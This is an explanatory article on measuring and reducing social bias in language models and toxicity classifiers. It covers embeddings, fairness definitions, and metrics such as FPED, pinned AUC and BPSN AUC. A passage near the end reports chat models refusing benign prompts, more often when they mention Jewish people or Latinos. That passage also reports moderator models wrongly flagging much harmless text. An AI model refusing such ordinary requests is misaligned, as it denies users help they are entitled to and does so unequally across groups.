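# Reducing social bias in neural language models with data augmentation and debiased embeddings

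## How language models learn associations with social groups

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on the words around them. It uses a neural network, which contains many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network on text, much of it from the web. That text reflects how people write about women and men, Muslims and Christians, or gay and straight people. The model learns some of these patterns as associations, for example between "nurse" and women. A text classifier, which sorts texts into classes like "toxic" and "harmless", can learn similar associations from its own training examples, such as one between the word "gay" and abuse.

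Researchers call the unwanted associations that language models learn about social groups "social bias". Since about 2016, they have worked on two kinds of remedy. Data augmentation changes the training text, for example by adding copies of sentences with "he" and "she" swapped. Debiasing an embedding alters the vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent words or texts, so that they carry less information about a group.

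### Words and the company they keep

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of "ongchoi", a recent borrowing from Cantonese. A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty leaves", which also appear near "spinach" and "chard", can guess that it is a leafy green.

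A program can make the same guess by counting. For each word, it records how often every other word occurs within, say, four words of it, and these counts form the word's vector. To compare two words, it computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors. This is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add the results) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means the words share no neighbours. Using Wikipedia counts for just three neighbours, "pie", "data" and "computer", Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "information" and "digital", and 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

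A word embedding in the modern sense is a shorter vector, usually of 50 to 1,000 numbers, that a program learns by prediction instead of counting. The best-known software for this is word2vec. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, described the version that most later work on bias refers to, skip-gram with negative sampling. It starts by giving every word two random vectors, one for the word as a target and one for the word as a neighbour of other targets. Then it moves through the text. At "the nurse folded her scarf", with "nurse" as the target, "her" is a real neighbour. The program also draws a few noise words at random from the vocabulary, such as "gravel". It estimates the probability that a word c is a real neighbour of the target w from the dot product of their vectors:

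P(c is a neighbour of w) = σ(c·w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

and it adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

L = −[ log σ(c_real·w) + Σ log σ(−c_noise·w) ]

where the sum runs over the noise words. The first term shrinks as the dot product of "nurse" and "her" grows, and the second as the dot product of "nurse" and "gravel" falls. Each step therefore moves "nurse" slightly towards "her" and away from "gravel". By the end of training a word's vector amounts to a compressed record of the contexts in which the word appears.

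### Why "nurse" ends up nearer to "she"

Word embeddings record associations with gender. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word2vec embedding trained on Google News, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They scaled every vector to length 1 and ranked occupations by w·(she − he), which is positive when the word w is nearer to "she" than to "he". "Homemaker" scored highest, followed by "nurse", while "maestro" and "skipper" scored lowest.

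Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". People often leave common assumptions unsaid and mention the exception. A program that only counted such pairs would classify "nurse" as a male word, so the word's association with women cannot come only from journalists writing it next to female words.

The embedding gives the opposite result because it depends on what Jurafsky and Martin call second-order co-occurrence. Two words are close in the embedding if they have similar neighbours, whether or not they appear next to each other. "Nurse" and "she" presumably share many neighbours, such as "her", and these outweigh the occasional "male".

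Some of these associations accurately reflect who does which job. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared the gender lean of occupation words with women's actual share of those occupations in the United States and found a correlation (r² = 0.46, so one accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other). *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reported a correlation of 0.57 between gender lean and official employment figures for 62 occupations in the United Kingdom. It is less clear whether embeddings exaggerate the real split. The 2017 paper interpreted its result as showing that the gender lean matches the real split in size as well as direction, while Jurafsky and Martin cite the published version of the same study for the view that the vectors are more skewed than the labour statistics.

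An accurate association can still be harmful. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, found that vectors learned from web text reproduce a range of associations that psychologists had measured in people. Some were innocuous, like the preference for flowers over insects. Some were true, like the proportions of men and women in different careers. Others were prejudices about race or gender. Training captures all of these in the same way, since each is a regularity in the text. Even a true regularity can mislead when a program applies it to an individual. For example, most nurses are women, but that is no reason to rank a particular man's application for a nursing job lower.

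Any single measurement of this kind is also somewhat noisy. Jurafsky and Martin warn that word2vec can produce different vectors from the same text because its starting point and noise words are random, and that individual documents can shift the result. They recommend training several embeddings on resampled documents and averaging the results.

### From fixed vectors to contextual ones

Word2vec stores one vector per word, so "nurse" has the same vector in every sentence. Current language models use the surrounding words to compute a new vector, called a contextual embedding, each time a word appears. The embedding of "nurse" can therefore differ between "the nurse shaved his beard" and "the nurse was on maternity leave".

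Two model designs matter for research on bias. Masked language models, such as Google's BERT, learn by filling in blanks. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2019) randomly selected 15% of the word pieces in each passage and trained the model to recover them from the text on both sides. They replaced 80% of the selected pieces with a blank marker and 10% with a random piece, and left 10% unchanged, so that the model would not depend on a marker that is absent from ordinary text. Masked models are generally used to classify or label existing text. GPT-type models, made by OpenAI and now many others, learn to predict the next word from only the words before it, which suits them to writing text.

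Both designs learn associations in the same way, by minimizing prediction loss. Suppose that in the training text nine out of ten pronouns after "the nurse said that" are "she" and the rest are "he". The model's loss on that phrase is lowest when it gives "she" nine times the probability of "he", so training pushes it toward that ratio. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that gender bias rose as the loss fell during training in the smaller neural systems of the time.

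The associations did not disappear with scale, at least at first. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, fed the model phrases like "The detective was a" for 388 occupations and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. For 83% of the occupations the male words were more likely, with nurse, midwife and receptionist among the exceptions. They also averaged a log ratio over occupations:

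average of log [ P(female word | phrase) / P(male word | phrase) ]

The average was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female words. Changing the phrase to "The competent detective was a" moved the average to −2.14, or more than eight times as probable, whereas "incompetent" barely changed it, at −1.15. OpenAI's researchers presented the analysis as preliminary, and GPT-3 is several generations old, so the numbers are dated. They still show that an association can depend on the surrounding words, which a single fixed vector cannot capture.

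### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most developers adapt a pretrained model, one already trained on a large body of general text, rather than train a new one for each task. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin describe this as a case of transfer learning, in which a system applies knowledge from one task to another. Work on bias often calls pretraining "upstream" and the task "downstream."

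Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Pre-training*, name two ways to adapt a pretrained model:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of the task, so the weights change. With BERT, a developer adds a small classifier on top of the network and trains the whole thing on labelled texts. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce all their results in at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors, starting from the pretrained model.
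- Prompting leaves the weights alone. The user writes an instruction, with or without worked examples, and the model continues the text. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples in their "few-shot" tests, and none in the "zero-shot" ones.

A prompt can steer how a model uses its associations with social groups, but they remain in the weights. Fine-tuning can weaken them, but it can also add new ones, because the labelled examples have regularities of their own. Brown and colleagues warn more generally that a large model fine-tuned on a narrow set of texts may learn patterns that hold only in that set. If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, the model can learn to treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity. Many chatbots today involve both steps, since their developers fine-tune them before users write any prompts.

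### Scores, thresholds and errors

A toxicity classifier usually gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and its operator picks a threshold above which the system flags a text. The system can wrongly flag a harmless text (a false positive) or fail to flag a toxic one (a false negative). The invented counts below are for 1,000 comments at a threshold of 0.5.

| | Flagged | Left up | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
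| 100 toxic comments | 80 | 20 | False negative rate: 20/100 = 20% |
| 900 harmless comments | 45 | 855 | False positive rate: 45/900 = 5% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that are flagged. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged comments that are harmless, which here is 45 out of 125, or 36%.

Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. At the equal error rate threshold, the share of toxic comments missed equals the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged. For example, if the classifier misses 10 of 100 toxic comments and wrongly flags 90 of 900 harmless ones at a threshold of 0.3, both rates are 10%. Researchers often use this threshold to compare classifiers whose scores run on different scales. A real website might well choose another, since half of the flagged comments in this example are harmless.

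To evaluate a classifier without choosing a single threshold, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the share of toxic texts caught against the false positive rate. The area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, called the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. For example, two toxic and three harmless comments form six such pairs, and if the toxic comment scores higher in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

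Group associations affect a comment's score. If the word "gay" slightly raises the score of any comment that contains it, more harmless comments with that word will cross the threshold, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

Many tests of gender bias use coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The nurse ran because he is late", a system should link "he" to "the nurse" as readily as it would link "she". A lower score for the "he" version suggests that the system associates nurses with women.

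### What the associations can do to people

In 2017, Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, divided harms into representational and allocational, a division that much of the field has adopted. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) describes both kinds. Representational harms concern how a system portrays a group. Stereotyping is the main example, along with using derogatory terms and leaving a group out. Allocational harms concern who gets opportunities or resources, as when a system unfairly screens out job applicants. A moderation system that wrongly removes people's posts causes a similar harm, because it takes away a chance to be heard.

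The same association can reproduce a stereotype or deprive someone of an opportunity. A model that always continues "The nurse said that" with "she" reproduces a stereotype, regardless of who is reading. Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of a lost opportunity. An employer searches for a computer science student at a university whose student pages are identical except for the names. Because the embedding places "computer programmer" nearer to male names, a search engine that relies on it ranks John's page above Mary's. Researchers have to test separately in each system whether associations in the embedding affect decisions.

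The boundary between the two harms is blurry. Stańczak and Augenstein classify a system's inaccuracy in recognising a group as representational harm, but elsewhere in their survey they classify a model's better performance on text about the majority gender as allocational harm. When error rates are unequal, asking what happens to the people whose texts the system gets wrong is therefore more informative than deciding which label applies.

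A developer can weaken an association by changing the training text, the word vectors, or the later training that fits a pretrained model to its task. Lu and colleagues changed the text by adding a gender-swapped copy of each training example. Bolukbasi and colleagues changed the vectors, removing the gender component from words like "nurse" while keeping it in words like "queen". Editing vectors is easier with word2vec, which stores one vector per word, than with a contextual model, which computes new vectors for every sentence. The later training may also undo a correction made at an earlier stage.

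## What counts as unintended bias and false positive bias

A toxicity classifier is supposed to treat toxic and non-toxic comments differently, so a definition of bias has to separate the differences its developers want from the ones they don't. Much later work adopted the distinction that Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) made in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, on a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Human raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion.

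### Intended bias, unintended bias and unfairness

Dixon and colleagues note that every model expresses some bias by design. The intended bias of their classifier is to give toxic comments higher scores than harmless ones. If it also distinguishes comments by the gender of the people they mention, which nobody intended, that is unintended bias. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues call this false positive bias, where harmless comments score too high because they contain certain identity terms (words that name a social group).

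They keep the word "unfairness" for the effects of using a model, in particular when it leads to different treatment of different people. Suppose a classifier scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. The effect depends on what a website does with the scores:

- If the site automatically removes comments above the threshold, people who write about topics where the word "gay" comes up naturally lose their comments.
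- If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may appear sooner. The people who wrote the other comments wait longer.
- If moderators read the comments in groups but publish them all at once, the bias may not harm any author.

Measuring the model alone therefore can't show who its bias will harm. Dixon and colleagues still chose to work on the model, since reducing its bias should make many uses fairer.

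One weakness of the definition is that it depends on the developers' intent. If a company decided that any mention of "gay" should trigger a review, the bias would no longer be unintended, but people who used the word would be no better off.

### From groups of people to identity terms

Dixon and colleagues first adapted a definition from earlier fairness research, under which a model contains unintended bias if it performs better for some demographic groups than for others. Developers often don't know who wrote or read a comment, so the second definition is based on content. Under this definition, a model is biased if it performs better for comments about some groups than for comments about others. The final definition, which they call identity term bias, is narrower still and compares the model's performance on comments containing different identity terms, using a hand-written list of 51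 terms.

Each version makes the bias easier to measure than the last, but the second leaves out who wrote the comment, and the third misses comments that describe a group without naming it. The third also picks up irrelevant uses of words like "black" and "white", such as in comments about paint.

The cause they found was an imbalance in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of comments overall. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had a similar share, Bayes' rule gives the proportion of comments with "gay" that were toxic:

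P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

More than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with about a tenth of all comments. "Homosexual" was also overrepresented in toxic comments, appearing in 0.8% of them and 0.2% of all comments. "Atheist" and "heterosexual" were not overrepresented.

The classifier could in principle use context to tell an insult from a harmless mention, but its training data had too few harmless mentions for it to learn the difference. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms, the bias fell, which supports their explanation.

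### Three related definitions

"Performs better" is vague, and fairness research offers several ways to make it exact. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group's comments:

P(flag | group A) = P(flag | group B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this rule. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and an equal share of unqualified applicants from another. And if the groups really do differ in how often they repay loans, the rule forbids even a perfect predictor. They proposed equalized odds instead, which compares only cases with the same correct answer y:

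P(flag | group A, y) = P(flag | group B, y), for y = toxic and y = harmless

A model that satisfies this has the same false positive rate for both groups and catches the same share of toxic comments about each.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, looked at individual sentences. Their test, counterfactual token fairness, asks whether a score changes when only the identity term does. If f(x) is the score of comment x, and x′ is the same comment with one identity term swapped for another, the test requires

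|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every such swap, where ε is a small permitted difference. Their baseline classifier failed badly. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic, and "Some people are straight" 2%.

A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two. In the invented example below, 10 of the 100 comments about Christians are toxic, as are 30 of the 100 comments about Muslims.

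| Model | Flags about Christians | Flags about Muslims | Only test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 toxic, 0 harmless | 30 toxic, 0 harmless | Equalized odds |
| B | 10 toxic, 10 harmless | 20 toxic, 0 harmless | Demographic parity |
| C | 5 toxic, 0 harmless | 15 toxic, 7 harmless | Counterfactual token fairness |

Model A makes no mistakes on these comments, but it flags 10% of one group's comments and 30% of the other's, so it fails demographic parity. It can also fail the swap test. Suppose all the harmless comments about Muslims concern food, and the model has learned to classify comments containing the word "Muslim" as harmless only when they are about food. It would then flag a harmless comment about a Christian football team if "Muslim" replaced "Christian". The data contain no such comment, so this error doesn't count among the model's mistakes.

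Model B has a lower threshold for comments that mention Christians, so it flags 20 comments in each group, and all of its false positives are in one group. Model C ignores identity terms and flags half of the toxic comments in each group, along with any comment containing the word "bomb". Swapping identity terms never changes its score, but it produces more false positives among comments about Muslims because the harmless ones more often discuss news about bombings.

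Garg and colleagues found something like Model C in practice. They replaced the identity terms on their training list with a single placeholder, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart and the score gap for those terms necessarily fell to zero. But the average difference between terms in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 0.082 to 0.114, while the corresponding difference for harmless comments improved from 0.084 to 0.039.

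Dixon and colleagues' definition is closest to equalized odds, which inspired their error measures. False positive bias is the half of that definition that concerns harmless text. They tested their classifier on artificial sentences made by putting every identity term into the same templates. A model whose scores never change with the term passes all three tests on these sentences, but on real comments the result can depend on which test is used.

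### Slurs, dialects and prejudiced labels

Some pairs of sentences should not get the same score. "That's so gay" is a common insult on internet forums, while "That's so straight" is not. A harmless comment about "black power" may become toxic if it says "white power" instead. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They focused their analysis on harmless comments because they expected fewer of these pairs there. A harmless comment usually stays harmless when the group it names is swapped for another, but an attack that relies on a stereotype of one group may stop working when it names a different one.

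Forcing equal scores on asymmetric pairs can make a model miss toxic comments. Garg and colleagues compared their baseline with a model trained to give nearly identical scores after any swap. The new model missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the baseline caught, and one of the researchers judged 27 of these to be asymmetric. They describe these 27 as a large part of the loss, but they are only about a third of it, so most of the missed comments need another explanation.

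Equalized odds handles these cases better because it relies on human labels. If raters call "That's so gay" toxic, flagging it counts as correct. Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, make a related objection to methods that teach a classifier to pay less attention to identity terms, since the terms are sometimes essential to a correct prediction. They found that among the comments with identity terms that a BERT classifier flagged, the correctly flagged ones tended to express more opinion than the false positives, such as "men and women are segregated in mosques".

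Dialect is a harder case because a classifier can be biased against a group's writing even when no identity term appears. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied tweets in African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. They trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% in White-aligned English. Dixon and colleagues' first definition concerns groups of people, so it covers this bias, but their final definition does not.

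In these results, which group the classifier appears to favor depends on the measure. Its overall accuracy was higher on African American English (94.3% against 87.5%), even though it flagged that group's harmless tweets five times as often. Most tweets in the dataset were labeled "offensive", and that label was correlated with the dialect, so a classifier that was too quick to call the dialect offensive would still usually agree with the annotators.

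The annotators' judgments are doubtful. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. With no extra information, workers judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their ratings. This fell to 33.1% when they saw what dialect the tweet was in, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The experiment shows that the labels depended on more than the text, but it doesn't establish which ratings were correct. Three quarters of the workers described themselves as White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

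Prejudiced labels can hide false positives. Suppose annotators wrongly label 30 of 100 harmless tweets as offensive, and a classifier flags those 30 plus 7 of the other 70. Its measured false positive rate is 7/70, or 10%, because the 30 mistakes it copied count as correct. The real rate is 37%. Hardt and colleagues present equalized odds as having the advantage that a perfect predictor always satisfies it, but this means that a classifier that exactly reproduces the annotators' prejudiced labels also satisfies it.

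The swap test doesn't use labels, so it can expose a prejudice against an identity term even if the annotators shared it. To test a dialect this way, someone first has to write an equivalent sentence. Sap and colleagues gave a few examples using Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity tool, which scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. Sometimes there may be no single correct label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) point out that automated moderation does not capture communities' varied attitudes towards reclaimed slurs.

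### Bias without a stated harm

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language systems and found that many never explained which behaviour was harmful, to whom, or why. In 23, the motivation was vague or missing. The papers' methods also often did not match their aims. Thirty papers cited allocational harms, such as lost jobs, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

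Dixon and colleagues' paper does fairly well in this review. Blodgett and colleagues list it among the papers with a stated motivation, including allocational harm, and its deployment examples specify whose comments would disappear or arrive late. But they classify its technique under representational harms only, in a category that includes differences in a system's performance between groups. The distinction between bias and unfairness therefore answers the objection in part. Dixon and colleagues identify possible harms but leave whoever uses the model to find out whether they occur. That seems reasonable for a developer who can't see every website, but it makes a low bias score weak evidence that any particular site treats its users fairly.

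Blodgett and colleagues also want researchers to explain why a difference matters. In the case of African American English, unequal error rates can get speakers' tweets removed, make the dialect look worse than it is, and push speakers to write differently. These errors add to a long history of treating the dialect as bad English. A definition based on error rates alone would give the same weight to an equal gap for people who write in legal jargon.

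### Filters and refusals in language models

Toxicity classifiers can also pass their biases on to language models, because developers use them to remove unwanted text before training. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), researchers at DeepMind trained models on web text filtered with Perspective. The strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of the documents. The researchers note that a threshold between 0.7 and 0.9 is more advisable for moderating comments.

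Perspective's bias was already visible in the output of a model trained without this filter. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the continuations that Perspective flagged, compared with 0.7% of all continuations. One of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% to be toxic, and the rest to be unclear.

If a filter makes similar mistakes on training text, it removes harmless examples that a model could have learned from. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering made the model worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalized groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, while the filtered models did worse on sentences about the women. Among the ethnic groups tested, performance fell most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

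After the strictest filtering, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective flagged contained "gay". False positives probably made up a larger share of the flagged text than before, because filtering had made toxic output rarer. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the model had become more hostile to gay people.

Newer filters show similar patterns. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One of the filters and all three guardrails flagged sentences mentioning transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences mentioning cisgender people. For Meta's Llama Guard, the rates were 38.1% and 21.5%. A list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people less often than those mentioning cisgender people (3.5% compared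 with 5.7%) because it contained no slurs aimed at transgender people.

These differences in how often the systems flag text show a failure of demographic parity. They would show false positive bias only if the flagged sentences were harmless. Many probably were, since two annotators would have kept about nine in ten of them. But that figure combines all groups and comes from a sample of 500 that deliberately included many disagreements between systems. The group comparison also used only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates don't apply to ordinary web text.

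Chat models can make the same kind of error by refusing harmless requests. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with publicly available weights and measured how often each refused benign prompts. This is a false positive rate that counts refusals instead of flags. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of benign prompts overall, but 16.32% of those mentioning Jewish people and 11.52% of those mentioning Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to answer a user who was "proud to be Jewish", on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

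The definition of false positive bias fits these refusals well, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The benign prompts about different groups were not matched pairs, so some of the difference in refusals may come from wording unrelated to the group. The audit also excluded closed models, including many of the most widely used chatbots.

A small gap between groups would not by itself make a model acceptable. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, asked language models to act as moderators and found that they wrongly flagged between 6% and 85% of harmless text. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, and one of its false positives was a writer's disclosure about themselves. Hu didn't compare groups, but a model could wrongly flag 85% of each group's harmless text and show no gap between them.

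*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found that models refused to write harmful content about some groups but not others, with differences by gender, sexual orientation, nationality and religion. This unequal protection is unintended bias but not false positive bias, because the model errs by complying when it should refuse, which is a false negative.

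## Measuring unequal errors in text classifiers

Developers usually test a classifier on examples held back from its training data. This measures its overall performance but can hide false positive bias, because the held-back examples have the same skew as the training data. Dixon and colleagues held back 31,866 of their Wikipedia comments. If "gay" was as common in these as in the training data, about 160 of them contained it, and only about 67 of those were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged all 67 would raise the false positive rate for the whole test set by less than a quarter of a percentage point. It would also be right about most comments containing "gay", since more than half of them were toxic.

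The results on this test set showed almost nothing about bias. The classifier's average AUC was 0.960 before Dixon and colleagues added harmless text to its training data and 0.959 afterwards. Its errors on identity terms had changed considerably, so the researchers needed a test set that would make those errors visible.

### Putting every term in the same sentences

Dixon and colleagues wrote templates, which are sentences with a gap for an identity term. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless with any group in the gap, and "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. Filling the gaps with each term on their list produced 77,000 sentences, roughly 1,500 per term, and half of the total were toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so if a classifier makes more mistakes with one term than with another, the difference must come from the term itself.

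To turn scores into decisions, they used the equal error rate threshold, which they worked out from the ordinary test set. They then calculated the false positive rate for all the template sentences (FPR) and for the sentences containing each term t (FPR_t). The false positive equality difference adds up the gaps between the two:

FPED = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

The false negative equality difference does the same with the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses:

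FNED = Σ_t |FNR − FNR_t|

Suppose a test has 100 harmless sentences about men and 100 about women, and a classifier flags 5 of the first hundred and 25 of the second. The overall false positive rate is 30/200, or 15%, so

FPED = |0.15 − 0.05| + |0.15 − 0.25| = 0.20

This equals the gap between the two groups' rates, 20 percentage points. The two are always equal when there are only two groups, because the overall rate lies between the groups' rates and its distances from them add up to the gap.

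The sum grows as groups are added. If five groups have a false positive rate of 5% and five have 25%, FPED is 1.0, even though no two groups are further apart than before. Two FPED values are therefore comparable only if they cover the same groups or if each is divided by its number of groups. Random variation also raises FPED, because absolute gaps can't cancel out and small groups have noisier error rates.

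Dixon and colleagues report an FPED of 74.13 for their original classifier, which is too high for a single run. FPED adds up one gap per term, no gap can exceed 1, and they used about 50 terms, so the total for one run can't be much above 50. They trained each model ten times, and the figure is probably the sum of all ten runs. That would make it about 7.4 per run, or an average gap of 15 percentage points per term.

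FPED also doesn't show which group is worse off. It would still be 0.20 if the classifier flagged 25 sentences about men and 5 about women, so a reader needs the rate for each group as well. FPED is zero whenever the false positive rate is the same for every group, even if that rate is high. It also depends on the threshold. If every harmless sentence about men scores 0.2 and every harmless sentence about women scores 0.4, FPED is 0 at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier flags all the harmless sentences about women and none about men, so FPED is 1.

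### Measuring bias without a threshold

Error measures that depend on a threshold have a serious drawback for a tool like Perspective, because each website chooses its own threshold, and some sites only use the scores to sort comments. Dixon and colleagues therefore looked for a measure based on AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

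They used a simulated example to show that calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss bias. The classifier scores comments containing "tall", "average" or "short", and it gives higher scores to comments containing "short", whether they are toxic or harmless. Within each group, toxic comments still mostly score above harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.93 for all three. The AUC for all the comments together is only 0.79, because many harmless comments containing "short" score higher than toxic comments in the other groups. The lower combined AUC reveals a problem but doesn't identify which group is affected.

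Dixon and colleagues' solution is pinned AUC, the AUC calculated on a mixture of equal numbers of comments from one group and from the full set. It is 0.84 for "tall" and "average" and 0.79 for "short", and the lower value correctly identifies "short" as the group with inflated scores.

The same team soon found a flaw in pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted half of the harmless template sentences containing "gay". The pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which would suggest less bias, even though the classifier hadn't changed.

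This is because pinned AUC averages over four kinds of pair. Each pair has one harmless and one toxic text, and each text can come from the group or from the full set. False positive bias shows up when a harmless text from the group is paired with a toxic text from the full set. These pairs make up a quarter of the total in the balanced template set but only about 17% after the deletion, so the same misrankings have less effect on the average.

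Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) stopped averaging the different comparisons and reported them separately in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. In the table, "background" means all texts outside the group, and "positive" means toxic.

| Measure | Texts compared | Problem it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Toxic and harmless texts, both about the group | The model can't tell toxic from harmless within the group |
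| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background texts and harmless texts about the group | False positives for the group |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background texts and toxic texts about the group | False negatives for the group |
| Negative average equality gap | Harmless texts about the group and harmless background texts | A shift in the scores of the group's harmless texts |
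| Positive average equality gap | Toxic texts about the group and toxic background texts | A shift in the scores of the group's toxic texts |

For the three AUCs, 1 is ideal and a low value indicates the problem. The average equality gaps compare texts that should score alike:

average equality gap = 1/2 − P(a background text scores higher than a text about the group)

The gap is 0 if the two texts are equally likely to score higher, +0.5 if the group's texts always score higher, and −0.5 if they always score lower.

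The equality gaps can detect a shift that leaves the AUCs unchanged. In the example with harmless sentences at 0.2 for men and 0.4 for women, if all toxic sentences score 0.9, every toxic sentence outranks every harmless one. All three AUCs are then 1, but the negative equality gap for women is +0.5. Whether the shift matters depends on the threshold a site uses. A threshold of 0.5 classifies all the harmless sentences correctly, but a threshold of 0.3 misclassifies those for women as toxic.

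A gap of +0.5 also doesn't show how large the shift is, since it would still be +0.5 if the scores were 0.20 and 0.21. Borkan and colleagues describe a pattern that none of the five measures detects, in which a group's scores are more spread out than other people's but the scores of its toxic and harmless texts still don't overlap.

### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used these measures to compare the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity model. Jigsaw had trained the sixth version with additional harmless text containing some of the affected identity terms. The table shows some of the results on the template sentences.

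| Term | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 | Negative equality gap, version 1 | Negative equality gap, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

In version 1, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" was 0.43, which is worse than guessing. A harmless sentence containing the term usually scored higher for toxicity than a toxic sentence without it. The subgroup AUC for the same term was 0.98, so anyone who had tested the model on each term separately would have thought it nearly perfect.

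The improvement in version 6 was large but incomplete. Most harmless sentences with "gay" now scored below the toxic sentences about other groups, but nearly all of them still scored above the other harmless sentences (equality gap 0.47). A site with a low threshold could therefore still have flagged many more harmless sentences with "gay" than other harmless sentences.

The templates probably make version 6 look better than it is, since Jigsaw had chosen its new training text to correct errors on some of the same words. Borkan and colleagues also built a more demanding test from 1.8 million comments posted on online forums. Raters labelled every comment for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities mentioned. The identity labels came from people rather than a word search, so they cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which contain no term from the list.

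Among real comments, 8% were toxic overall, compared with 14% of those mentioning women and 28% of those mentioning gay or lesbian people. With this imbalance, the pairs that reveal false positive bias against gay people would make up only about 10% of the pairs in a pinned AUC, so this metric would have understated the bias against one of the groups most affected.

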